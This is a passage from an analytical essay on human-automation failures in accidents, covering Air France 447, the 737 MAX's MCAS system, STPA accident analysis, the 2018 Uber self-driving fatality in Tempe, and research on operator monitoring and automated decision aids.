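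This reversal probably did not decide the outcome. BEA judged that by then it was almost certainly too late to recover, and that only a very determined crew with a clear understanding of the situation might have managed it. The reversal may have prevented the captain from recognising the stall, because he entered the cockpit just as the warning stopped.

### Whether the iced probes explain the rest

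If faulty airspeed sensors were enough to explain the loss of Air France 447, the same icing should usually lead to similar trouble on other flights. The BEA studied 13 other flights on which A330s or A340s lost reliable airspeed in the cruise. The autopilot disconnected on all of them. Every aircraft stayed within its limits, and apart from some deliberate descents, the altitude varied by no more than about 1,000 feet. On one flight, the speed was wrong continuously for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. On Air France 447, the left display was wrong for 29 seconds, the standby instrument for 54 seconds and the right display for at most 61 seconds.

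The iced probes were therefore not enough to cause a crash. Failing to use the procedure was not enough either, because the records show no sign that any of the 13 crews who survived used it. An analyst who stopped at that decision error would not have explained why Flight 447 crashed.

A 2003 flight by the Brazilian airline TAM is a closer comparison. After at least two probes iced up, both pilots pulled the nose up, one of them with the side-stick as far back as it would go, and the nose reached 13 degrees. But they responded to the stall warnings by pushing the nose down hard, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. This one flight suggests, but can't establish, that the response to the warning mattered more than the first startled pull.

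The icing continued to cause problems after the probes had cleared. The stall warning's threshold depends on speed, so the false speeds cut short the first two warnings. These lasted about a second or less and probably seemed spurious, which would have made the third harder to believe. The jumping arrow and the returning guidance bars were also after-effects of the icing. But the left display had been correct for 15 seconds when the continuous warning began, and all three displays were correct for roughly 40 seconds before the stall made them invalid. The pilot's actions therefore caused the second loss of speed readings, and a diagnosis that ran only from input to action would mistake that loss for a cause of those actions.

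To choose remedies, BEA asked whether another crew in the same situation would have done the same. It concluded that surprise, the unused procedure and the disbelief in the first stall warning were not specific to these pilots, so it recommended changes to design and training. The design changes were a dedicated message for this kind of fault, a visual stall indication and a review of how the warning behaves at very low speeds. The training would include practice at high altitude and in being surprised. The sustained pull on the side-stick was harder to generalise, and BEA could only list possible reasons for it. Asking about another crew is useful because investigators can check the answer against evidence from other crews, which they usually can't do when they ask what one pilot was thinking.

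### The 737 MAX: the same questions for a machine

The MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tend to push the nose up. Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) to counter this. As first delivered, MCAS worked only when a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. If the angle of attack passed a threshold, MCAS tilted the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to bring the nose down. The aircraft had two angle-of-attack sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

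On the Lion Air flight the left sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On the Ethiopian flight the difference was about 59 degrees. Both machine and crew can go through the four functions:

| Function | MCAS | The pilots |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Received a false angle | Received a false stall warning, and speeds and altitudes that disagreed |
| Decision | Nose down, which was correct for that angle | Had to choose among several procedures |
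| Action | Moved the stabiliser as commanded | Brought the nose back up, more than 20 times on Lion Air |
| Control | No check against the second sensor and no limit on repetition | Had to divide attention among the alerts |

Like the operator with the stuck pump gauge, MCAS acted on a false input, and by Fass's test it carried out its prescribed function perfectly. A human operator might have looked at a second gauge or wondered why a colleague kept undoing his work, but MCAS had no such check. If a pilot used the trim switches on the control wheel to reverse its movement, MCAS waited five seconds and, if the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again.

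In a 2019 statement on the Lion Air accident, Boeing described a redesigned MCAS that activates only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, responds only once to a false reading, and never commands more nose-down trim than a pilot can counter with the control column. The first change protects the input, and the other two add the missing control. The rule that a high angle of attack calls for nose-down trim did not need to change.

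Besides triggering MCAS, the false angle-of-attack reading set off the stick shaker, which rattles the control column to warn of a stall, and corrupted the speed and altitude displayed on the captain's side. The Air France pilots did not respond to a real stall warning, while the MAX pilots had a false one that lasted for minutes. Training pilots simply to trust stall warnings, or simply to doubt them, would have helped one group and hurt the other.

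A different Lion Air crew had flown the same aircraft with the same fault the day before. They countered several nose-down movements, and then the captain switched off the electric trim with two cutout switches. He switched it back on, saw the problem return and switched it off for good. The crew flew on to their destination, trimming by hand. Like the 13 Airbus flights, this flight shows that pilots could recover, but this crew needed several activations and a test of the electric trim to do so. They also had a third pilot in the cockpit who was free to watch.

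### How quickly pilots were supposed to react

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined Boeing's safety assessment of MCAS in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, a set of recommendations issued in September 2019. It reported that Boeing had rated an unintended activation as a "major" hazard. This is the second lowest of four ratings, below "hazardous" and "catastrophic", and it covers faults that reduce safety margins or add to the crew's workload. The rating determines how much protection the design needs, so a catastrophic rating would have ruled out dependence on a single sensor.

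Boeing's rating assumed that pilots would readily recognise the movement, counter it at once with the column or the trim switches, and follow the memorised procedure for a runaway stabiliser if the movement continued. Guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, allowed this assumption. It said that pilots would take "immediate action" to relieve unusual forces on the column, so such forces would not last for any significant time. According to the US House transportation committee's 2020 report on the MAX, Boeing expected pilots to react within about four seconds, although one of its own test pilots had taken more than ten in a simulator.

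Boeing tested the assumption with pilots in a simulator, but the engineers produced the fault by moving the stabiliser directly, without simulating a failed sensor. The test pilots saw the trim wheel turn, felt the column grow heavy and saw the nose drop, but had few other signs of trouble. In the accidents, the stick shaker had been rattling since take-off, and the crews also saw messages that the speeds and altitudes disagreed. Each message had its own checklist. The crew of the earlier Lion Air flight worked through three checklists, and only the one for a runaway stabiliser dealt with MCAS.

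The movement also did not look like the fault pilots had learned to expect. Boeing reasoned that they would recognise a *continuous* nose-down movement as a runaway. MCAS moved the stabiliser for about ten seconds, stopped when the pilot trimmed against it, and started again five seconds later. On the Ethiopian flight the first movement lasted nine seconds. The captain began to trim against it 12 seconds after it began, three times as long as Boeing had allowed, and reversed only part of it. That is a plausible reaction for a pilot who was also dealing with a false stall warning.

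The NTSB cites research in which competing alerts used up people's mental capacity and narrowed their attention, so they responded late or dealt with the wrong problem first. In a closely connected aircraft, one failed sensor can set off an alert in every system that uses it, and those alerts may not identify the sensor as the cause. A warning meant to report disagreement between the two angle-of-attack sensors did not work on most MAX aircraft because Boeing had mistakenly tied it to an optional display. US rules already required alerts to be understandable when several occur at once.

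The parallel the NTSB saw with Air France 447 extends beyond the alerts. The loss of all airspeed readings on the A330 was also rated "major", and that rating also relied on pilots to diagnose the fault quickly and apply the procedure. Robert Sumwalt, then the NTSB's chairman, said that both MAX crews had responded differently from what the manufacturer and the regulator had expected (AINonline, *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB*, 2019). Of the four functions, the manufacturers had assumed that the operators' perception, decision and action would all work.

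### Three investigations and where they stopped

Indonesian investigators blamed the Lion Air crash on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems (Euronews, 2019). Molloy's *Lion Air Flight 610* (2019) reports that they listed nine contributing factors. According to a summary of the official report, KNKT's *Final Report B38M (PK-LQP) en route northeast of Jakarta Indonesia* (2019), mechanics had fitted the faulty sensor before the previous flight. That flight's crew described the defects incompletely, and nobody fixed the fault.

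The Ethiopian investigators named only MCAS as the probable cause. According to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023), they concluded that its repeated nose-down inputs had put the aircraft into an "unrecoverable" dive. The participating French and American investigators accepted the role of MCAS but objected that the report neglected the crew's performance. The NTSB (2022), which published its comments separately because the Ethiopian report had left them out, argued that the crew could have recovered by using the procedures that existed at the time. Aviation Week's *Ethiopian-Led 737 MAX Probe Ignores Human Factors Issues* reports that some of those involved thought pilot performance had played a greater part in the sequence of events than the design had.

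National interests may have played a part in this dispute, since Boeing is American and the airline belongs to the Ethiopian state, but leaving out the pilots also has practical consequences. If MCAS alone explains the crash, nobody needs to find out why trained pilots who had heard about the first accident still lost the second aircraft. The answer could improve training, alerts and the next manufacturer's assumptions.

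The investigators also disagreed about why the Ethiopian sensor failed. The Ethiopians suspected an electrical fault, while the NTSB (2023) thought a bird had probably struck it. The difference is important to the sensor's maker but hardly matters for the design of MCAS, because a system that depends on one sensor is unsafe however that sensor fails.

### Leveson's control loops

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, starts from cases like MCAS, in which machines do harm while working as designed. In her accident model, STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes), she treats safety as a control problem in the engineering sense, where a controller gives commands to a process and receives feedback about it. The controller may be a pilot, a computer, a company or a regulator. Each relies on a model of the process, such as a pilot's idea of what the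 aircraft is doing or a few values stored in a computer. Accidents tend to happen when that model no longer matches the process.

STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) is her method for finding such accidents before they occur. The analyst:

1. names the losses to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them;
2. draws the controllers, their commands and the feedback each one receives;
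3. asks of every command whether it would be unsafe to omit it, to give it, to give it at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or to stop it too soon or continue it too long;
4. looks for reasons why a controller might do so, including false feedback and a wrong model.

On the MAX, the Lion Air crew that crashed never switched off the electric trim, which was unsafe because MCAS kept pushing the nose down. The Ethiopian crew switched it off, as the procedure required, but while the stabiliser was still tilted nose-down. This stopped MCAS but also disabled the electric trim that the pilots needed to reverse the tilt, so they had to keep pulling hard on the column. The recorder shows brief electric trim inputs about half a minute before impact, which means that the power was back on, and MCAS then pushed the nose down a final time.

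An analyst who split the task into perception, decision and action would probably judge the Ethiopian crew's use of the cutout switches correct. STPA flags it, because the same command can be safe or unsafe depending on the state of the aircraft. After the Lion Air crash, an FAA directive had told pilots to move the switches to cutout and leave them there. It noted that they *could* first use the electric trim to relieve the forces. An analyst working through STPA's third step would have had reason to make trimming first part of the procedure.

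The method also covers people who were nowhere near the cockpit:

| Controller | Unsafe control action | False or missing information |
|---|---|---|
| MCAS | Repeated nose-down trim in normal flight | A false angle from one sensor |
| Lion Air's pilots | Did not switch off the trim | Nobody had told them that MCAS existed |
| Lion Air's maintenance staff | Returned the aircraft to service with the fault | An incomplete defect entry |
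| Boeing | Let MCAS rely on one sensor | Simulator tests without the other alerts |
| FAA | Accepted the assumptions about pilots | No established method for checking them |

A split applied only to the operator would miss every row except the second. It also would not easily capture the interaction between the first two rows, where a pilot and a computer moved the same stabiliser in opposite directions, each without good information about what the other was responding to.

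The same reasoning fits Air France 447. Airbus, Air France and the regulators knew that probes iced up. They considered the risk under control because a procedure existed and the earlier flights had stayed close to their paths. According to the BEA, they did not notice that crews were not using the procedure, partly because the crews' incident reports left so much out. Their model of the pilots was wrong, and the feedback was too weak to correct it.

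### How the two approaches compare

The table above was easy to write because the official investigations had already found nearly everything in it. As far as their published conclusions show, they did not need STPA to do so. The fair test of a method for predicting accidents is whether it finds problems that its users do not already know about.

In their *STPA Handbook* (2018), Leveson and John Thomas report that in several comparisons STPA found all the scenarios that older hazard analyses had found, and many more. In some of these comparisons, the system had already had an accident that the analysts did not know about, and only STPA found its cause. These results are encouraging, but they come from the method's developers. Most of the older methods, such as fault trees, trace equipment failures, so the comparisons do not show that STPA is better than a good diagnosis of operator error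 by function.

A comparison closer to accident investigation is less favourable to STAMP. In 2012 Paul Salmon, Miranda Cornelissen and Margaret Trotter used three methods to analyse an accident in which six students and their teacher drowned in a New Zealand gorge. The methods were STAMP; HFACS, a fixed list of causes; and AcciMap, a diagram of causes at each level from the scene up to government that grew out of Rasmussen's work. The results differed considerably, and the researchers recommended AcciMap with a list of causes added. One team's analysis of a single accident provides little evidence of reliability, and nobody seems to have tested which approach leads to remedies that prevent more accidents.

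STPA is also weaker at explaining the operator's thinking. An entry such as "pilot does not switch off the trim" does not show whether the pilot missed the movement, misunderstood it or was busy with something else, and those may need different remedies. Recent work tries to address this by combining the two approaches. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies of autonomous ships, combines an extension called STPA-Cog with IDAC, a model from nuclear safety that divides a crew's work into information, decision and action. It finds that unsafe actions by remote operators cluster in emergencies and at handovers, when a person takes over from the machine. The Air France co-pilots faced an emergency and a handover at the same time.

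This seems the most sensible use of the functions. The control loops show where an unsafe command could arise and who else could have prevented it, and the functions help explain why one operator gave that command. The review proposes a framework but does not test it against accidents, so it is still unclear whether the combination works better in practice.

### Design and certification since the accidents

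The first changes were to equipment. Air France fitted new probes to the first of its A330s on 30 May 2009, two days before the crash, and finished the fleet by 11 June. European regulators then banned the old type from A330s and A340s. The MAX was grounded for 20 months, as Flightradar24 notes, while Boeing and the regulators changed the aircraft. US airlines could fly it again from late 2020.

Alerts have been slower to change. According to the NTSB, the European response to BEA's call for a dedicated warning was rated "partially adequate", and the file was closed in February 2019, between the two MAX crashes. In 2020 the US Congress barred the FAA from certifying new airliners, starting two years later, unless they had a modern alerting system that helps crews to prioritise. In 2022 Congress exempted the remaining versions of the MAX. In exchange, Boeing must give the whole MAX family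 an additional, calculated angle-of-attack value and a way for pilots to silence a false stick shaker, on a timetable tied to the certification of the largest version, the MAX 10.

The assumptions about pilots are the hardest part to fix. The NTSB asked the FAA to develop validated methods for testing how pilots recognise and respond to failures, and then to require manufacturers to use them. The FAA revised its rules for assessing system failures in 2024, but the revision deals mainly with faults that stay hidden until something else breaks. After Air France 447, European test pilots reassessed the loss of several probes in an Airbus simulator and confirmed the "major" rating. Unlike the Air France crew, they knew beforehand which failure to expect.

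## The Uber crash in Tempe, 2018: an operator who was meant to monitor

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Rafaela Vasquez, the operator in the driver's seat, was there to watch the road and take over if the car made a mistake. Unlike the pilots of Air France 447 and the two 737 MAXs, who had aircraft to fly when their sensors failed, Vasquez had very little to do except watch. She was looking down for about a third of the time the car was moving.

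### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo SUV fitted with Uber's own sensors and software. It had been driving itself for 19 minutes and was travelling at about 44 mph. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) presents the car's data alongside video from a camera facing the operator.

| Seconds before impact | Uber's software | Operator |
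|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Has not yet detected Herzberg | Looks down towards the centre console |
| 5.6 | Detects her and classifies her as a vehicle outside the car's path | Looking down |
| 5.2 | Unknown object, standing still | Looking down |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and unknown object, either standing still or moving along the next lane | Looking down |
| 2.6 | Bicycle, first standing still, then moving along the next lane | Looking down |
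| 1.5 | Unknown object, partly in the car's lane; plans to steer round it | Looking down |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path; registers an emergency and holds back braking | Looks up about 0.2 seconds later |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alert and plans to slow gently | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages | Turns the wheel, at 39 mph |

Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

Each time the software changed its classification of Herzberg, it discarded her earlier positions. Without them it could not calculate her speed or direction, so it treated her as standing still. If a classification lasted long enough, the software predicted that she would travel along the lane, as a vehicle or bicycle normally would. It also had no provision for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk, although Uber trained its operators to expect them.

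Uber's engineers deliberately limited hard braking because they worried that the car would brake violently for hazards that did not exist. When a situation called for braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.7 g), or for a very abrupt onset, the software waited one second so that it could check the hazard or the operator could take over. It did not alert her that it was waiting. After that second, it would brake hard only if this could still prevent the collision. It would not brake hard just to make the impact less severe.

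By a rough calculation, the car would have hit Herzberg at about 35 mph instead of 39 if it had started braking 1.2 seconds before impact, within its existing limits. With the more abrupt onset of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, it would have hit her at about 23 mph.

The Volvo also had its own emergency braking, which switched off whenever Uber's software was driving because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brakes could not rank commands from both. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk. Its system would have warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds, avoiding her in 17 variations and hitting her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, but in a track test with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the standard car also either stopped in time or slowed considerably.

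### Both sides, function by function

The car's sensors worked, but its software failed at decision because it did not settle on what the object was or where it was going. Action failed by design, both during the software's one-second wait and after it. The software also lacked anything like control, since it was not designed to slow the car when an object's classification kept changing. Like MCAS on the 737 MAX, it did what its designers had specified.

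Vasquez's failure came before perception, in control, which steers attention. She was looking at the centre console, so she could not have seen a pedestrian. The failure looks like a perception error because she missed correct and readable information. The NTSB found that she had a clear line of sight to Herzberg from the moment the car detected Herzberg. Better street lighting or reflectors on the bicycle's wheels would help an operator who is looking at the road, but would have done little for Vasquez.

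Vasquez's attention lapsed repeatedly during the drive. She looked down 23 times in the three minutes before the crash. Her longest glance down, 26.5 seconds, came on the same stretch of road during her first loop of the route. Records from a video service show a television programme streaming to her account from 9:16 pm, a few minutes before the car reached a public road.

Accounts differ on what the operator was looking at. She told the NTSB that she had been attending to the tablet on which operators recorded the car's mistakes, but its data showed no such activity. According to LAist's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, her lawyers later said she was reading a messaging program for Uber employees on a work phone while the show played on her own phone on the passenger seat. The camera showed neither phone's screen.

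The remedy depends on what the operator was doing, which is disputed, though "failure of control" covers every version. If her attention had drifted, shorter shifts might help. If she chose to watch television, she broke a rule she knew, and supervision is the more obvious remedy. If she was reading work messages, Uber should not have been sending them to operators who were supposed to be watching the road.

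An attentive operator would probably have avoided the crash. The NTSB estimated that she would have had two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and respond. That estimate may be cautious, because a car braking as hard as the police found possible at the site can stop from 44 mph in about 70 feet, a distance it covers in 1.1 seconds at that speed. The evidence on visibility is less certain. In the car's video, Herzberg emerges from the dark only two seconds before impact, but investigators who visited the site at night could see much better than the video suggests. A police officer in the same car spotted a colleague standing in for Herzberg from 637 feet away, although he was driving at 5 mph and knew what to look for.

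The NTSB also tried to diagnose Herzberg's error but could not. She may have failed to see the car or misjudged its speed, both errors of perception, or she may have assumed it would brake, an error of judgement. Her blood tested high for methamphetamine, which can impair perception and judgement.

### Why people are poor monitors

Bainbridge had described Vasquez's position 35 years earlier. Engineers install an automatic system because it can do a job better than the operator, then ask the operator to check that it is working properly and to take over when it fails. Automation makes taking over harder. Skills fade without use, so a formerly experienced operator who has only been monitoring may now be inexperienced, and has to take over when something unusual is wrong. The operator also lacks context. Operators of manual plants sometimes came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get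 a feel for what the process was doing, but there is no time for that in an emergency.

Bainbridge, citing studies of vigilance, wrote that even highly motivated people cannot keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Norman Mackworth, of the applied psychology unit in Cambridge, ran the classic experiment to find out why wartime radar operators missed their targets. His volunteers spent two hours watching a pointer move round a blank dial, one step each second. They had to press a key whenever it made a double step, which it did twelve times every half-hour. They missed about 16 percent of the double steps in the first half-hour, 26 percent in the second and 28 percent in the last.

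The volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end, so "impossible" overstates a real decline. The decline also does not explain the Tempe crash well, because Vasquez had been on public roads for only 39 minutes and her longest glance away came in the first half of that time.

Complacency, meaning too little checking of a machine that usually works, fits better. In a 1993 experiment that the NTSB cites, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had volunteers steer and manage fuel by hand in a simplified version of a pilot's work. An automatic system dealt with engine faults, and the volunteers had to step in whenever it missed one. For some volunteers the system's reliability stayed constant, at either 87.5 or about 56 percent, while for others it switched between the two every ten minutes. Volunteers with the constant system caught about 33 percent of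 its failures, and those with the changing system caught about 82 percent. When volunteers only had to monitor the engines, they caught nearly all of the failures.

So people neglected a system when it behaved predictably and they had other things to do, and reliability alone did not make them complacent. Vasquez had completed the route 73 times with the car driving itself, and on her last trip it had prompted her to take over only once, for a few seconds. Complacency helps to explain why looking away felt safe to her. It explains the television programme less well, because Parasuraman's volunteers were busy with tasks the experimenters had assigned. Complacency also differs from following a machine's wrong advice, where the operator attends to the machine but trusts it too much.

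Bainbridge's remedies would have applied to the Uber car. She wrote that an operator who must notice a rare event quickly needs artificial help, "if necessary even alarms on alarms". She thought a process that can fail within seconds and without warning needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. Uber had switched off the Volvo's automatic response and built a one-second delay into its own.

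*The ironies of human factors* (2025) returns to Bainbridge's argument and objects to treating variability in human performance only as a liability, since few of the usual safety measures would work without it. Uber depended on this variability because it expected its operators to handle whatever the software could not, but it gave them working conditions that made them less likely to do so.

### What "inattention" leaves out

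Vasquez was inattentive, but an explanation of what happened also has to include what made inattention likely. There is a good deal of evidence about that.

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record what the software did. About five months before the crash, Uber gave both jobs to one person, and it told the NTSB that the change allowed it to run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other companies, such as General Motors' Cruise, used two people. The tablet probably did not distract Vasquez, since she had not touched it for 19 minutes, but a colleague in the next seat would have noticed that she was watching a television programme.

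Wired's *‘I’m the Operator’* (2022) describes lonely shifts on repetitive loops and managers urging operators to "crush miles". Adam Caplinger, an operator in Pittsburgh, took a photograph at a red light on his first day alone in a car and reported himself. Managers showed him video of himself still typing on his phone after the car moved off, which he did not remember. Flavio Beltran, who had designed the company's poster against using phones at work, also lost his job for taking a photograph. Both said they would not have done it with a second person in the car.

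Supervisors could have checked the in-car video, but the NTSB found that they rarely did and found no sign that anyone had ever reviewed Vasquez's. Even so, Uber caught 18 operators using phones in the 11 months to February 2018. Wired reports that five days before the crash, a manager in Uber's self-driving truck division emailed executives asking them to bring back the second operator.

The French investigators of Air France 447 asked whether another crew would have done the same in that situation. The 18 cases suggest that many of Uber's operators might have looked at a phone. Vasquez spent a third of the drive looking away, which may have been an extreme case of a common problem, but the cases do not show how many others would have done so. Nobody recorded how often supervisors checked, so there is no way to calculate a rate.

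Naming the conditions also leads to better remedies than telling operators to pay attention. When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it put two people in each car, limited time in the driver's seat to four hours a shift and installed a camera that sounded a chime when the operator looked away for several seconds. It also left Volvo's emergency braking on and removed the one-second wait. In Uber's simulation of the crash, the new software, which brakes regardless of what the operator is doing or why, began braking more than four seconds before the original moment of impact.

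### The board's finding and the criminal case

The NTSB gave the probable cause as "the failure of the vehicle operator to monitor the driving environment" and the automated system, because her phone had distracted her. It listed the contributing factors as Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing, and Arizona's lax oversight of testing. The board did not name the software's design in that statement, but criticised it in separate findings.

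Although the board had named an operator as the cause, it addressed all six of its recommendations to organisations: two to the federal road safety regulator, two to Arizona, one to an association of state vehicle authorities and one to Uber. The board evidently thought that changing institutions would prevent more deaths than correcting operators one at a time.

Marc Green, a human factors specialist, finds this inconsistent. In *Death By Uber 4*, he argues that blaming "automation complacency" locates the fault in the operator's mind when it lies in her circumstances. In his view, investigators tend to call the last event before an accident its probable cause and everything earlier a contributing factor, and the last event is usually something an operator did. Uber had far more time and knowledge to prevent the crash than Vasquez did.

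Green is right about the label, because nothing in the board's evidence shows that the operator's failure mattered more than the company's. But he goes too far in calling her behaviour inevitable. Nobody could watch the same road with full attention for 73 circuits, but an operator could fall short of full attention without looking at the console for 26 seconds. Green also objects that the car gave no timely request to take over. That would be a strong objection to a system designed to make such requests, but Uber had told its operators to watch the road themselves and not wait for one.

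The courts dealt only with Vasquez. A prosecutor from another county reviewed the case first, because the local office had worked with Uber. She found "no basis for criminal liability" for the company, without giving reasons, and asked for expert analysis of what the person in the driver's seat could have seen (Polk, 2019). DW's *Safety driver charged in fatal Uber crash* (2020) reports that local prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020 and that she pleaded not guilty. In July 2023 Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment. The Maricopa County Superior Court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (*Sentencing Order*, 2023).

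At the hearing, the prosecutor said that Vasquez had one job, to keep her eyes on the road. Her lawyer replied that once Uber had put her in the car alone, a crash was "not a question of if but when", as LAist reports. Both statements can be true. A court has to decide whether a person did what the law required of her, but it doesn't have to explain why operators in her position look away.

A civil court can divide responsibility more finely. In 2019, a Tesla driver using Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, bent down to find a dropped phone, and his car killed a young woman standing beside a parked vehicle. In August 2025, a Miami jury assigned 67 percent of the responsibility to the driver and 33 percent to Tesla.

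### Drivers and remote assistants since the crash

Many cars on sale can now steer and keep their distance by themselves, but most of these systems still require the driver to watch the road. Carmakers check this with sensors that detect a hand on the steering wheel, or with cameras that track the driver's head and eyes. A hand on the wheel is weak evidence of where the driver is looking, and a driver whose eyes are on the road may be thinking about something else. In 2024 the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a US body funded by insurers, rated the safeguards on 11 of 14 such systems as poor.

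Alerts change how drivers behave. In another of the institute's studies, also from 2024, 14 people drove a Tesla with Autopilot for about 12,000 miles in total and received 3,858 reminders to pay attention. They usually responded within a few seconds, and after the first week the number of reminders that escalated to a stronger warning fell by 64 percent. But as the drivers learned how the reminders worked and how to satisfy the system, they also looked away and did other things more often.

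Cameras that monitor drivers also don't remove the automated system's own limits. Ford's BlueCruise lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on some highways while a camera checks that they are watching. In early 2024, Fords using it hit stationary cars at night in San Antonio and Philadelphia, killing three people. The federal road safety regulator widened its investigation in January 2025. It reported that Ford had designed the system not to respond to stationary objects detected at long range at speeds of 62 mph and above, to avoid false braking. Uber's engineers had made a similar trade-off, which also left the driver to deal with the hazards the system ignored.

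How long drivers need to take over depends on whether taking over means making a first response or regaining steady control. Bo Zhang and colleagues combined 129 studies in 2019 and found an average of about 2.7 seconds between a request and the driver's first response. In a 2014 simulator study, Natasha Merat and colleagues found that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle, which supports Bainbridge's point about context. When the Uber car signalled Vasquez to take over earlier in her trip, she did so in three seconds. If an alert had sounded when the car first detected Herzberg and Vasquez had responded as quickly, she would have had 2.6 seconds left, enough to stop. However, the software then had no data indicating that the object was a hazard, and an operator would soon learn to ignore alerts that sounded for every uncertain object.

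Driverless taxi services such as Waymo have removed the person in the driver's seat. Their cars can send questions to remote assistants, who do not normally drive. The assistants don't need to keep watching an uneventful road, because each question prompts them to pay attention, but they can become overloaded. When a power cut disabled traffic lights across San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars sent so many requests for confirmation that some waited for answers and held up traffic. The arrangement also depends on the car's software detecting when help is needed. Uber's software repeatedly reclassified Herzberg over four seconds, but that uncertainty never triggered an alert.

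## Experiments that automate one function at a time

Uber's software did the sensing, analysing, deciding and steering, and left the operator to watch, so the crash can't show which of those jobs an operator can most safely hand over. An experimenter can find out by automating one job at a time, leaving the rest to the operator, and then making the machine give a wrong answer. Such experiments also test the idea behind diagnosis by function, since the functions would explain little about the operator's errors if it made no difference which one the machine had taken over.

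### The four-stage model

Most of these experiments use a scheme from Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*. It divides the work a machine can do for an operator into four stages, which match the operator's own functions fairly closely:

| Stage | What the machine does | Example in a hospital | Operator's function |
|---|---|---|---|
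| Information acquisition | Senses, filters or highlights data | Draws attention to an abnormal symptom | Perception |
| Information analysis | Combines data into an assessment | Diagnoses the illness | Decision (what is going on) |
| Decision selection | Recommends or chooses a response | Recommends a treatment | Decision (what to do) |
| Action implementation | Carries out the response | Pumps the drug into the patient | Action |

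Each stage can run anywhere from manual to fully automatic. At the third stage, a machine might list some options, recommend one, act on its choice unless the operator objects, or act without consulting the operator. The levels of automation are mostly independent, so a doctor can choose the treatment unaided after a fully automatic diagnosis. On Air France 447, the flight director showed the pilot where to point the nose, but he moved the controls himself. MCAS on the 737 MAX carried out all four stages automatically.

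This table has no row for control. When a machine takes over a stage, the operator gains the new job of checking it, which belongs to control. Parasuraman and colleagues wrote that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity", and they wanted designers to weigh the risk of complacency before choosing a level of automation. But an analyst who works only through the four stages will miss this checking.

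The model implies that operators should fail differently, and usually worse, when decision automation errs than when information automation errs. An operator given a wrong analysis misunderstands the situation but still has to work out what to do, and may notice in the process that something doesn't fit. With a wrong recommendation, the operator can simply follow it without assessing the situation at all. Both errors are input-channel faults, so the prediction concerns how likely the operator is to catch them.

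An aid's recommendation can also be wrong when the diagnosis behind it is correct. Recommending surgery means weighing the harm of an unnecessary operation against the harm of an untreated disease, and a doctor who weighs them differently may rightly reject the advice.

### Where the ice is, or what to do about it

The best-known test examined how pilots respond to icing. Ice on the wings and ice on the tail can both make an aircraft pitch down suddenly, but they call for nearly opposite responses. A pilot whose wings are stalling should lower the nose and add power, while one whose tail is stalling may need to pull back and raise the flaps. A prompt response can therefore make things worse if the pilot misjudges where the ice is.

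In *Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty*, Sarter and Schroeder (2001) divided 27 pilots into three groups of nine, and each pilot flew 20 simulated approaches in icing conditions. One group had no aid, one had a status display that showed where the ice was, and one had a command display that showed the pilot what to do about it. Sarter and Schroeder made the aid wrong on some approaches and varied when the ice appeared, whether the pilot was familiar with that kind of icing, and whether the autopilot was on.

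The results in professional pilots matched the pattern the model predicts. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were wrong, pilots using them handled the ice worse than pilots with no aid, and the loss was greatest with the command display and in unfamiliar icing.

The status display also did harm. "Ice on the tail" is a machine's conclusion, and when it is false, a pilot who believes it will choose the wrong response for good reasons. An investigator who finds that a pilot followed a false status display should not fault the pilot's decision and should examine the ice sensor, as with the stuck pump gauge. The command display makes the diagnosis harder, because the pilot's actions would look the same whether he considered the advice and agreed or simply obeyed.

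Sarter and Schroeder concluded that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work unless designers can assume a perfectly reliable aid. Some invented numbers show what that rule costs. Suppose pilots choose correctly 80 percent of the time without help. With a status display they are right 90 percent of the time when it is accurate and 75 percent when it is wrong, and with a command display the figures are 95 and 50. If the aid is accurate on a share *r* of approaches, the two displays do equally well when

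75 + 15*r* = 50 + 45*r*

which gives *r* = 0.83. Above that, the command display produces more correct choices overall, although its errors are harder to recover from. A photocopier's designer would choose it. For an aircraft close to the ground the average matters less than the worst case, and there the rule makes sense.

### Choosing a target

Ericka Rovira, Kathleen McGarry and Parasuraman tested several kinds of decision automation in *Effects of imperfect automation on decision making in a simulated command and control task* (2007). Eighteen volunteers worked under time pressure to find the most dangerous enemy unit on a map and match it with a friendly unit that could attack it. Sometimes the computer only supplied relevant information, such as distances. At other times it ranked every possible pairing, listed the best few, or showed only the best one.

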